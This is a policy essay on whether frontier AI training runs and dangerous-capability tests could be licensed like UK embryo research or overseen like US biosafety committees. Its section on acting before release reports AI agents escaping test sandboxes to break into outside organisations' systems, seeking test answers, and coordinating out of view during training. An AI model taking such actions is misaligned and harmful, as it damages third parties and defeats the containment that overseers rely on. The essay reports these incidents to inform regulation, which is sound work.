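# Licensing High-Risk AI Experiments Case by Case

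## What would it mean to license a single AI experiment?

An experiment licence is legal permission for one research project. Starting the project without it is an offence, or at least a breach of the rules. Britain licenses research on human embryos this way, and the United States has put some experiments on dangerous pathogens through a comparable review. The licence covers only the work set out in the applicant's protocol, a written plan that states the experiment's purpose, methods, limits and safeguards, and the point at which it ends.

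Whether the same arrangement could work for the most capable AI systems is both a practical and a moral question. Someone would have to define where one experiment ends and the next begins, someone else would have to judge each experiment, and the work would have to wait for that judgment.

### What a government can approve

Regulators can approve a company, a facility, a product or a project. Bank regulators decide whether to approve the company by looking at its owners, managers and capital, and leave individual loans to the bank. A nuclear power station's licence covers the site and the way the operator runs it. A medicine needs approval before anyone may sell it. A British scientist who wants to work on human embryos needs approval for the project from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

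All of these have an AI counterpart. A government could license a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a data centre, a finished model, or a single training run. The choice matters because each leaves something unexamined. A developer with a company licence can start a project that nobody in government has heard of, and product approval comes too late to prevent problems in the laboratory. Licensing each experiment closes those gaps but requires a new decision every time.

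Unlike the milder tools often grouped with it, a licence bars an experiment until an official approves it. Under a notification rule, the developer tells the authority what it is about to do and then does it. An audit checks whether a company's practice matches its promises, usually once the work is under way. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Independent verification, incident reporting, the power to halt deployment and liability are separate items, and another item covers controls on training, internal deployment and containment. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to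 the often less powerful organisations that deploy their systems.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of current capability. It begins as a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer's computers have the network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This uses thousands of specialised chips, typically for weeks or months.

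Later training turns the result into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which Mills (2026) describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* as trial and error with rewards for passing tests. The model attempts a task, and a scoring system grades the attempt. Training then strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including cheating, which more capable models are better at.

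Staff and outside evaluators test the model during and after training to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Meanwhile, employees may use it for the company's own coding and research. The last stage is release, when the model becomes available outside the company, though some models are never released.

An experiment licence would fit at two points in this sequence. The first is the start of a frontier training run, the computation that produces the model. The developer would apply before pretraining, and perhaps again before a large round of reinforcement learning, since new abilities and unwanted behaviour can appear during that stage. The second is the start of dangerous-capability research, which deliberately produces, draws out or measures an ability that could cause severe harm, often to guard against it. A standard example is switching off a model's safeguards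 and asking it to break into a computer system. This kind of licence is a poor fit for everyday internal use, which has no protocol or end point, and for release, which is a product decision.

The two candidates for licensing, frontier training runs and dangerous-capability tests, have little in common apart from the risk. A frontier training run is huge and expensive, and its results are hard to foresee. A dangerous-capability test can be small and cheap, and a laboratory may run a great many of them to study the danger itself.

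### Why act before release?

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes several ways an unreleased model can do harm. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse the model, and the model can pursue goals that nobody gave it, during internal use or even during training. Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can end the risk from customers by withdrawing the model, but once the weights exist someone can steal them, even if the company never trains the model further. METR compares this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before deployment.

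In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI companies' models had been getting into other organizations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the test answers. A week later OpenAI added that the pre-release model among them was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release.

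OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), identifies that prototype as the main driver and traces the events back to training. In May, during reinforcement learning, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages in shared software and found a way onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. OpenAI calls the affair a "warning shot" and says it delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs in response.

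The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic had left off the safeguards it puts on generally available models because it wanted to measure raw ability. It says those safeguards would have blocked what happened, so for this kind of harm the tests were more dangerous than the released product.

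On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that examines frontier models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The testers were not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A week later Meta was also investigating how its agents had compromised other organisations' systems in tests, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026).

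The known damage was modest. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and the worst of Anthropic's cases exposed a database table with several hundred rows. But the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed nothing. That is a problem for relying on liability, because victims can't sue over an injury they don't know about.

Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said those models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to keep future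 frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

These are anonymous accounts of what people fear, without measurements. The possibility of internal-only models still matters a great deal for the choice of rule, because a control that takes effect at release does not cover a model that is never released.

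### The case for control at release

The opposing view is that most harm can happen only after a model is released. A model used only inside a company has a limited number of users, all of whom the employer can identify, while a released model may have millions, some of them malicious. A developer that publishes a model's weights also cannot withdraw them. METR partly agrees. It accepts that a framework built around testing before release makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption, and it regards such testing as probably necessary in any case. The test incidents do not settle the question either, because experts who spoke to Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, and the remedy may simply be to build better ones.

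If Anthropic's experiment had needed a licence, a reviewer reading the protocol could have asked who had checked that the test machines were offline and who was watching the logs. Anthropic names both precautions among those that might have prevented the incidents. But the protocol would have stated that the models had no internet access, because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew otherwise, and a reviewer working from paper would probably have approved it. An inspector at the facility might have found the open connection. OpenAI's models got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about, so an inspector would probably have missed it. The incidents are a good argument for some public control before release, but a weaker one for licensing individual experiments.

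The British government has preferred to act later still. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Leong said on the government's behalf that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, by the bodies that already oversee areas such as data protection and equality (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Lord Leong answered that ministers had to be careful about the level at which they regulated and were still working out which was best. In a further debate on 4 June, a peer asked whether the government would consider regulation "at the point of development" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

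### Where the embryo comparison comes from

In the January debate, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, cited embryo research as an example to follow. She pointed to the committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which worked out between 1982 and 1984 what Britain should allow in embryology, including a 14-day limit on research embryos. According to Parallel Parliament, she said AISI was doing good scientific work on what AI models currently do, but was not asking what they should do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to build a social and moral framework for advanced AI, with a legal one to follow. Lord Leong did not take up the idea in his reply.

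On 26 January, during a question about superintelligent AI (systems that would surpass human intelligence in every area), she asked again whether the government would consider a commission like Warnock's. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not promise one. She answered that AISI already looked at the science and implications of AI and worked with other research institutes, and that this approach was "bearing great fruit", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

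Three days later, the proposal drew support in a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the debate, praised Warnock for thinking through the moral question before the technology arrived. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and backed Harding's commission instead. Lord Clement-Jones said the Lords' committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, to no effect. Baroness Lloyd did not mention the commission in her closing speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

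Harding asked for an ethical inquiry. A licensing system would also need a rule, a body to apply the rule to each application, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. A commission on AI could do its work well without settling whether anyone can license a training run.

### Six tests

That depends on six things, and the incidents of 2026 illustrate each. A licence needs a definable unit. OpenAI's incident involved several models, training runs that began in May and an evaluation in July, and it is not obvious whether that counts as one experiment or a dozen. The authority needs enough capacity to review the applications it receives. Anthropic's review alone covered more than 141,000 runs, although a single protocol might cover thousands of them. The authority also needs to decide quickly. The model at the centre of OpenAI's incident began reinforcement learning in May or June and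 was taking hacking tests by early July, so a review of a few months could have lasted longer than the work itself.

Expertise is in doubt when a developer's own staff can see early signs of trouble without understanding them, and when the state's best testers have an incident themselves. Lord Markham worried about enforceability in the debate of 29 January, arguing that superintelligent AI would take far fewer resources to build than a nuclear weapon and would be much easier to hide. The last test is how much licensing would hold back good research. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. It uses those evaluations to learn what safeguards a model needs, and a slow licensing queue could delay the same work for much longer.

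## How does the UK license embryo research, and how well does it work?

Embryologists in the UK have needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) for each embryo research project since August 1991. The HFEA describes itself as the first regulator of its kind in the world, so its history is the longest available test of case-by-case research licensing.

### From the Warnock report to the 1990 Act

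In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, produced its first baby in 1978. That left Britain with human embryos in laboratories and no law about what anyone could do with them. Margaret Thatcher's government responded by setting up the Warnock committee, whose 1984 report introduced the 14-day limit, according to PET's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*. (PET is the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with fertility and genetics.)

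Parliament took six more years to pass the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, and its licensing provisions came fully into force the following summer. Until then, embryo research had no legally binding regulation (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*).

After reviewing the Act in the 2000s, ministers wrote in the *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007) that it had worked well and had allowed medicine and research to progress. They still proposed to merge the HFEA into a larger regulator covering all human tissue. That merger never happened, and the HFEA remained in place after the last major revision of the law in 2008.

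### What no licence can permit

Section 3 of the Act bans researchers from creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence. The HFEA can grant a licence for a particular project.

No licence can allow a scientist to keep an embryo after the "primitive streak" appears, or to put a human embryo into an animal. Ministers can add to these prohibitions by regulation. The Act also prevents anyone from placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman, because it allows only a "permitted" embryo to be used. Such an embryo must come from an unaltered egg and unaltered sperm, have unaltered DNA itself, and contain no cells from anywhere else. The only exception is for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which a mother can pass on through a small separate set of genes. A single licence cannot cover both treatment and research, and the Nuffield Council states that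 no embryo used in research may be placed in a woman.

The primitive streak is a groove that gives the embryo its symmetry. It marks the start of gastrulation, when the embryo reorganises into the three layers of cells that later form the organs. Scientists could easily disagree about whether a faint groove has appeared, so the Act treats the streak as present by the end of 14 days from the day the creation of the embryo began, not counting any time the embryo was frozen. An inspector can check the number of days from the laboratory's records.

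### What the HFEA must decide

Within those limits, the HFEA has to find that the work is "necessary or desirable" for at least one of eight purposes. These are:

- learning about serious disease
- developing treatments for serious disease
- learning what causes other conditions present from birth
- improving infertility treatment
- learning what causes miscarriage
- developing better contraception
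- detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation
- learning how embryos develop

The last purpose is so broad that almost any serious embryology fits it. The list would rule out testing cosmetics on embryos, but it does little to separate good embryology projects from poor ones. Research that seeks basic knowledge that might later help with serious disease also qualifies, and ministers can add purposes by regulation.

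Under the stricter test, the HFEA may not grant a licence unless it is satisfied that using human embryos is "necessary" for the research. The Act does not add "or desirable" here. An applicant who could get the same answer from mouse embryos or stem cells should fail this test.

A research licence lasts at most three years. It covers one project, at named premises, under one named supervisor whom the Act calls the "person responsible". The HFEA can attach whatever conditions it thinks fit.

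Creating, keeping or using an embryo without a licence carries up to two years in prison, and doing something that no licence could permit, such as growing an embryo past 14 days, carries up to ten. An applicant who knowingly or recklessly gives the HFEA false information on an important point also risks two years. That threat gives the HFEA some reason to believe what applicants tell it, but it can't prevent an honest mistake like Anthropic's belief that its test machines were offline.

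### How an application moves through the system

Before the HFEA decides on an application, the researcher needs approval from a research ethics committee, which considers, among other things, what donors will be told and what they will sign. The HFEA expects the application to come with evidence of that approval, the consent forms and a fee.

Outside experts then review the science. The applicant answers their criticisms, and the reviewers may reply. HFEA inspectors visit the laboratory and write a report with a recommendation. The report goes to a Licence Committee, which has a legal adviser and works through a checklist based on the Act. Some applications go to an Executive Licensing Panel instead.

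A licence holder must report to the HFEA every year on the research and the embryos it used, and inspectors may return between renewals. When the licence expires, the researcher must apply again and satisfy the committee on the same points as the first time. If the committee seems to depart from its earlier decisions, it has a heavier duty to explain why.

### The gene-editing licence of 2016

The HFEA's *Licence Committee* minutes (2016) show how licensing worked in a difficult case. Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, wanted to renew the licence for a project begun in 2005. Her team studied how early embryos develop and derived stem cells from embryos left over from IVF, and she now wanted to edit the embryos' genes as well.

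The tool was CRISPR/Cas9, in which a guide molecule leads a DNA-cutting enzyme to a chosen gene. When the cell repairs the cut, it often leaves the gene broken, so researchers can learn what the gene does by seeing what goes wrong without it. Niakan's first target was OCT4. Mouse embryos without this gene fail to form the inner cells that would become the body, but her team had evidence that the gene behaved differently in humans. They planned to get the method working in stem cells before trying it on embryos.

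Two inspectors visited the laboratory on 20 October 2015. They checked storage records, labelling, security and the information given to donors, and found very little wrong. One incubator for the new work had no lock and stood in a room shared with other research groups. A standard licence condition says that embryos donated to one project may not be used in another, so Niakan promised to leave the incubator empty until it had a lock.

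The inspectors recorded only one major fault, which was that Niakan had no ethics approval for gene editing. This was partly because the ethics committee had told her to get the HFEA's licence first, while the HFEA wanted to see the ethics approval in her application. After several conversations, the ethics committee relented and accepted her application for review on 11 December, but it had not reached a decision when the Licence Committee met on 14 January 2016.

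Four people sat on the Licence Committee that day, with a bishop as deputy chair. They accepted that Niakan needed human embryos, because some of the gene products she wanted to study are absent from mouse embryos at the same stage, and stem cells cannot reproduce everything an embryo does in its first days. The committee found that the work served three of the permitted purposes: understanding embryo development and, in the much longer term, treating infertility and developing treatments for serious disease.

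It also considered how many embryos she would use. During the previous three-year licence, the project had received 736 embryos, thawed 367 and found 118 good enough for research. Her new plan was divided into stages, with an estimate of the number needed for each, and she would start a new stage only if the results of the previous one justified it.

The lawyer said the committee could adjourn or grant the licence with a condition. The committee renewed the licence for three years, on condition that none of the new work began until the ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA had acknowledged the evidence. The licence committee also asked to see the project's annual reports itself and to decide any future application from the project.

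The committee treated stem-cell culture, gene editing and attempts to grow cell lines resembling the early placenta as one project, which was by then ten years old. The HFEA therefore licenses something closer to a research programme than a single experiment, and a scientist can carry out many tests under one licence. This keeps the number of decisions small. It also means that a major change in the work, such as gene editing here, can reach the HFEA as an amendment to a project it has already approved several times.

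### Should a committee overrule its reviewers?

Both outside experts had doubts about Niakan's plan. One could not support the research. This reviewer thought gene editing would need embryos at the one-cell stage or soon after, and questioned whether Niakan could get enough such embryos and whether they would be normal. The other reviewer asked whether the design kept the number of embryos as low as possible and whether the team had enough experience with the technique, and also suggested RNA interference, a method that reduces a gene's activity without cutting the DNA.

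Niakan answered both at length. HFEA staff thought she had broadly dealt with the first reviewer's concerns, and that doubts about feasibility did not necessarily affect whether the work was necessary or desirable. The committee also concluded that feasibility should not affect its decision. It sided with Niakan on the choice of method because CRISPR had proved efficient and well targeted in other studies. It took the second reviewer's suggestion of an alternative as a sign of support for studying gene function in embryos, which seems a generous reading.

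This can be read as a regulator asking for expert advice and then disregarding it. An experiment with no chance of working wastes the embryos, and it is hard to see how using them was necessary for anything.

Reviewers advise the committee, which makes the decision. The Act sets tests of necessity and purpose but no separate test of feasibility. Scientists often disagree about whether a method will work, so if every reviewer had a veto, a single sceptic or rival could stop a project that the law allows.

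The reply is fairly convincing in this case, mainly because the plan was staged. If the first reviewer had been right, the project would have failed early and used few embryos. The same reasoning would be much weaker for an experiment that carries most of its risk in the first step. Niakan's renewal is also only one case, so it doesn't show how often the HFEA goes against its reviewers.

### Staff, money and time

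Research is a small part of the HFEA's work. The Nuffield Council counted 18 licensed projects in November 2025. The HFEA had the equivalent of 85 full-time staff and an operating income of £6.8 million, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). Most of its staff spend most of their time on fertility clinics. In the year to March 2026, the HFEA oversaw 136 clinics and research establishments, carried out 92 inspections and processed more than a thousand reports of incidents at clinics. Its decision-makers received only three applications for new licences of any kind and 50 for renewals, about twice the previous year's number of renewals.

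The HFEA took an average of 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, from inspecting an applicant to telling them its decision. That was slower than the previous year's 54 days but within its target of 80. The average covers all licences, most of them probably for clinics, so research applications may take more or less time. It also excludes the time before the inspection, including the time spent preparing an application. Niakan's committee met about twelve weeks after her inspection, close to the recent average, but she still couldn't start the new experiments at that point.

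The HFEA's money comes mainly from fertility treatment. Around 85% of its revenue funding in 2025-26 came from licence and treatment fees and a little bank interest, and the health department supplied the rest. When clinics carried out fewer treatment cycles than expected, the HFEA's income fell while its computing costs rose. It put off some spending and delayed recruitment. So a fall in demand for IVF can leave the regulator of embryo research short of staff, even if the research hasn't changed.

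### What happened when the cases piled up

Research licensing covers 18 projects and has never involved large numbers. A related task gives a better idea of what happens when there are many cases to license.

Couples who know they could pass on a serious genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos before choosing one to place in the womb, but only for conditions the HFEA has approved. To approve a condition, an HFEA committee must be satisfied that a person with the abnormality has a significant risk of developing a serious disability or illness. People disagree about what counts as serious, and the Nuffield Council notes a debate about whether the process takes enough account of people who live with these conditions.

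The committee considered 45 of these applications in 2024-25 and 84 in 2025-26. The HFEA completed 95% of them on time in the first year and 34% in the second.

Those percentages aren't directly comparable because the target was cut from 75 working days to 60 in December 2024. Some of the late cases in 2025-26 would have been on time under the old target, but the published figures don't show how many. A fall from 95% to 34% is still very steep, and it came as the workload nearly doubled. The HFEA was also replacing its old inspection and licensing database, and it lists the pressure on the teams doing that work among its risks. A shortage of staff time is an obvious possible cause of the delays, though the annual report doesn't give one.

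The HFEA reports that it approved 84 new conditions in 2025-26, and that its committee considered the same number of applications. If the two figures count the same cases, the committee didn't refuse any. The review may still have been useful, because clinics may avoid making hopeless applications when they know someone will check them. But families were waiting longer for decisions that, as far as the totals show, were all approvals.

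The approvals have one advantage over research licences, which cover only the project they name. Once a condition is on the list, the decision can also serve later patients.

### Embryos the law didn't foresee

Scientists have recently learned to use stem cells to grow structures that resemble human embryos or parts of them. These are known as stem-cell-based embryo models. Some, called gastruloids, closely resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. They generally lack the region where the brain would form and the supporting tissues an embryo needs to implant in the womb. Other models are more complete.

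The Nuffield Council reported in 2025 that the UK has no specific legal framework for research on embryo models. A laboratory can grow a gastruloid, which is one such model, without a licence for the experiment, while a scientist who keeps a real embryo until day 15 could go to prison for ten years. One reason scientists use models is to study stages of development that the 14-day rule prevents them from studying in embryos. But this difference in treatment looks stranger as the models come to resemble embryos more closely.

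The Act gives little help in deciding when an embryo model counts as an embryo. It defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", and includes eggs that are being fertilised or going through any other process that could produce one. Parliament recognised that science might produce things the definition didn't cover, so since 2009 ministers have been able to widen it by regulation, without a new Act, though not to include anything containing non-human DNA.

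In the meantime, PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, tried to fill the gap by proposing a code of practice in 2024. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes an ethical framework from the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues. Neither the code nor the framework has the force of an HFEA licence.

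### A limit that only Parliament can extend

The 14-day rule is still clear, but scientists can now reach the limit. For decades embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most. In 2016 researchers reported keeping them alive for 12 or 13 days, and many scientists have since argued for a later limit. Much of the interest is in the two weeks after day 14. The law firm Bristows (2023), in *Human embryo research*, explains that researchers can study tissue from aborted foetuses only when it is more than 28 days old, which leaves a "black box" between days 14 and 28.

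The HFEA has recommended that the government change the law to allow embryo research up to 28 days. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days, which Parliament would set in law, while the HFEA could set a lower limit for each experiment. Applicants who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a particular time limit, and the HFEA would write it into the licence as an enforceable condition.

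Neither proposal can take effect until Parliament acts. Ministers can use regulations to forbid more kinds of embryo research, but not to extend the 14-day limit. This protects the promise Parliament made to the public in 1990, but it means embryologists must compete with the government's other priorities for parliamentary time. The HFEA began work on wider reforms to the Act in 2021 and published its proposals in 2023. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, reported in 2026 that legislative reform had not moved forward that year.

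Those reforms are mostly about the regulator's powers. The HFEA's briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), calls much of the 1990 Act fit for purpose and flexible enough for a fast-moving science, but describes the oversight system as "inflexible". The HFEA can't inspect good clinics less and bad ones more in the way it would like. It also can't fine anyone. It can suspend or remove a licence, but that may close a clinic and disrupt patients' treatment. The HFEA's examples all concern clinics, but a research laboratory that repeatedly broke a minor licence condition would pose the same problem, because the strongest penalties are too severe for most breaches.

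### Did clear rules help British science?

Supporters of the system often say it has been good for research as well as for public confidence. They argue that scientists can work openly on a sensitive subject because Parliament has set the limits and a regulator enforces them. Thompson says Britain is known worldwide as a leader in the safe and ethical regulation of fertility treatment and embryo research.

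The Nuffield Council found that the number of published British studies using embryos had risen steadily. British scientists pioneered the genetic testing of embryos and developed mitochondrial donation, partly through research on embryos created for that purpose. By July 2025, eight children had been born through mitochondrial donation, apparently free of the disease their mothers carried. All of this happened under licensing, so licensing did not prevent it. It is harder to say whether licensing helped, because nobody knows what British embryology would have looked like without the Act.

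However, patients donated only 675 embryos to research in 2019, 96% fewer than the roughly 17,000 donated in 2004. The Nuffield Council heard that one busy laboratory might use about 300 a year, so the 2019 total would have supplied about two such laboratories. Many donated embryos are also unusable, as the figures from Niakan's project show.

Licensing is only partly to blame for the fall. One suggested reason is that scientists have turned to stem cells, which would have happened under any system. Another is the consent rule, which requires patients to donate their embryos to a specific, named project rather than to research in general. Each project therefore needs a link with a fertility clinic, and only 12 clinics, about one in ten, actively recruit donors. This is a drawback of working project by project, because a couple who are happy to donate may find no project at their clinic. The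 rule also has a purpose, since people may feel quite differently about gene editing than about research to improve IVF.

Publications rose while embryo donations fell, and the Nuffield Council has not found a clear explanation. Researchers may be learning more from each embryo, or publishing results from work done years earlier. Either way, the number of donated embryos is a poor measure of how much research gets done.

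In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, wonders whether the 14-day limit was ever a moral constraint, or only a signal to the public that some things were off limits. When Parliament adopted the limit, no one could keep an embryo alive nearly that long, so it had little if any effect on what scientists could do. They began asking for an extension once they were close to reaching it. Smajdor also points out that the people promising medical benefits from longer research are the ones who would gain most directly from permission to do it.

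Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute takes the opposite view of the extension. He says scientists understand very little about the period between 14 and 30 days, when organs such as the heart begin to form, and that Britain is fortunate to have the HFEA to oversee such work. Praise from a leading scientist in the field is some evidence in the HFEA's favour, even if he has an interest in the outcome.

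Smajdor's history still weakens the case for the 14-day rule as a model. The limit barely constrained researchers for its first 25 years, so their success in that period is weak evidence of how science fares under a limit that does constrain it. Even now it is hard to tell how much research the rule is preventing, because the Nuffield Council's review found no study anywhere that had grown a human embryo past day 14, including in countries where the law might allow it.

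## What do biosafety committees show about letting institutions approve their own experiments?

In Britain, a single national regulator oversees embryo research. In the United States, by contrast, most genetic engineering experiments need approval only from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which the university or company doing the work appoints. There were 1,362 of these committees in September 2019, according to *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019).

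### From a moratorium to local committees

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species, and that can copy itself in a living cell. As *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains, many of the people who first made it in the early 1970s were biochemists, who had less experience handling dangerous organisms than microbiologists did. Some scientists became worried and called for a voluntary moratorium until a conference could assess the risks.

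That conference met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Individual scientists organised it (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and lawyers, doctors and journalists also attended. The participants agreed that every experiment's design should include containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They also sorted experiments into classes and advised delaying some until scientists knew more.

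The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had already set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974. The RAC turned the Asilomar conclusions into guidelines, which NIH published in 1976. Institutions that wanted grants for recombinant DNA research had to create a local committee to review its risks.

Some officials wanted formal regulations instead of guidelines, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), and members of Congress proposed bills that would have covered privately funded work. None passed, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working, as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* notes. The rules are therefore still conditions of federal funding.

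### Six levels of review

In the current NIH Guidelines, NIH (2024) sorts experiments into six categories.

| What the researcher needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Approval from the NIH director and the IBC, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control |
| Approval from NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC | Cloning the genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin |
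| Approval from the IBC and all other relevant authorities | Putting engineered genetic material into people in a clinical trial |
| Approval from the IBC | Adding genes to disease-causing microbes; growing more than 10 litres of engineered culture |
| Notice to the IBC when work starts | Creating genetically modified mice that need only the lowest level of containment |
| Nothing | Buying genetically modified mice |

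In the notice category the committee still reviews the experiment, but the researcher doesn't have to wait for the result.

The researcher sends the committee a short application identifying the source of the DNA, the sequences, the organism that will receive them, any foreign protein the researcher hopes to produce and the planned containment. The committee then checks the facilities, the procedures and the staff's training, and decides whether the containment is strong enough. It chooses among four biosafety levels, starting from a list that sorts microbes into four risk groups by how badly they harm healthy adults and whether treatments exist. A modified microbe can be more or less dangerous than its parent, so the list alone can't determine the level. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", so two competent committees could set different levels for the same experiment.

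The Guidelines also define the start of research as the point when someone introduces the engineered material into an organism, a cell or a virus. If the Guidelines don't explicitly cover a proposal, the committee can't authorise it until NIH has decided what containment it needs. Once the NIH director has approved an experiment in the top category, NIH staff can treat a later proposal as equivalent and exempt it from the full procedure, provided there is no important difference and no new information about the risk. This comes close to a class licence, a single permission for every experiment of a given type.

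### Who sits on a committee, and who has to obey it

An institutional biosafety committee must have at least five members, who together know enough to judge the safety of the research. At least two members, such as local health officials, must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interests. Institutions doing the more dangerous work must also have a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee and inspects the laboratories.

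Committee members can't take part in reviewing a project if they expect to work on it or have a direct financial interest in it, except to answer the committee's questions. But they can review their colleagues' work, and on a large committee the two outside members can easily be outvoted.

Any institution that receives NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow the Guidelines for all such research done there, even if a private company pays for it. Other federal agencies have also adopted them. Companies with no federal money are encouraged but not required to follow them, though some cities have their own rules.

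Breaking the Guidelines isn't a crime, unlike unlicensed embryo research in Britain, but NIH can suspend or end funding for the project or for all the institution's recombinant DNA research. It can also require the institution to get NIH's approval in advance for any or all of its recombinant DNA projects. This second penalty is more interesting because it makes self-approval a privilege that an institution can lose.

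### How national review shrank

NIH began loosening the Guidelines within a few years. Through the late 1970s and early 1980s, it moved decisions to the local committees, cut duplicate reviews and exempted some kinds of experiment, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that by 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe and the RAC was running out of work. The RAC then took up gene transfer, which meant trying to treat patients by putting genetic material into their cells.

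The RAC reviewed proposals case by case at the national level. In 1985, one of its subcommittees published guidance with more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for applicants, well before anyone submitted a protocol for a human trial. The RAC approved the first protocol in 1988, after a delay. The Institute of Medicine reports that the investigators had been reluctant to hand over safety data in case it hurt their chances of publication.

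Applications multiplied in the early 1990s, many of them similar. The RAC struggled to keep up, and criticism of it grew. It introduced a faster procedure in 1993. Two years later NIH agreed to limit public review to novel protocols, leaving the main responsibility for gene therapy to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. In 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the RAC. After public resistance it kept the committee but took away its power to approve individual protocols.

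In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene transfer trial. Investigators found failures in reporting serious side effects, sharing information between the FDA and NIH, and handling researchers' conflicts of interest. NIH tightened parts of the system in response. From 2000, its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held public reviews before local committees decided, so that the local committees could use its advice.

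The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2014 that the RAC should review only exceptional protocols. NIH adopted that approach in 2016, and afterwards only about 1% of protocols needed RAC review, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026). NIH ended the reviews in 2019 and replaced the RAC with NExTRAC, a committee that discussed new biotechnologies in public but did not review individual treatments. The government told NExTRAC's members in May 2025 that it was closing the panel as part of an efficiency drive, and they met for the last time that September.

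This history is good evidence that regulators can relax strict rules as people learn more. NIH's power to amend its own Guidelines helped, and it did so 28 times between 1994 and 2024. By contrast, Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has stood since 1990 because only Parliament can extend it.

But the relaxation took decades, and after the RAC withdrew, the FDA still had to authorise each gene therapy trial and local committees still had to approve it. The closure of NExTRAC also differed from the earlier changes. Finch and Gostin see it as part of an erosion of scientific expertise in the federal government, and nobody seems to have argued that new biotechnologies had stopped raising new questions.

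AI may offer less opportunity than biology to learn from experience. Biologists gained confidence partly because they used the same bacteria and the same techniques thousands of times. A good safety record with one generation of AI models is weaker evidence about the next, which may be able to do things the last one couldn't.

### How well do the committees work?

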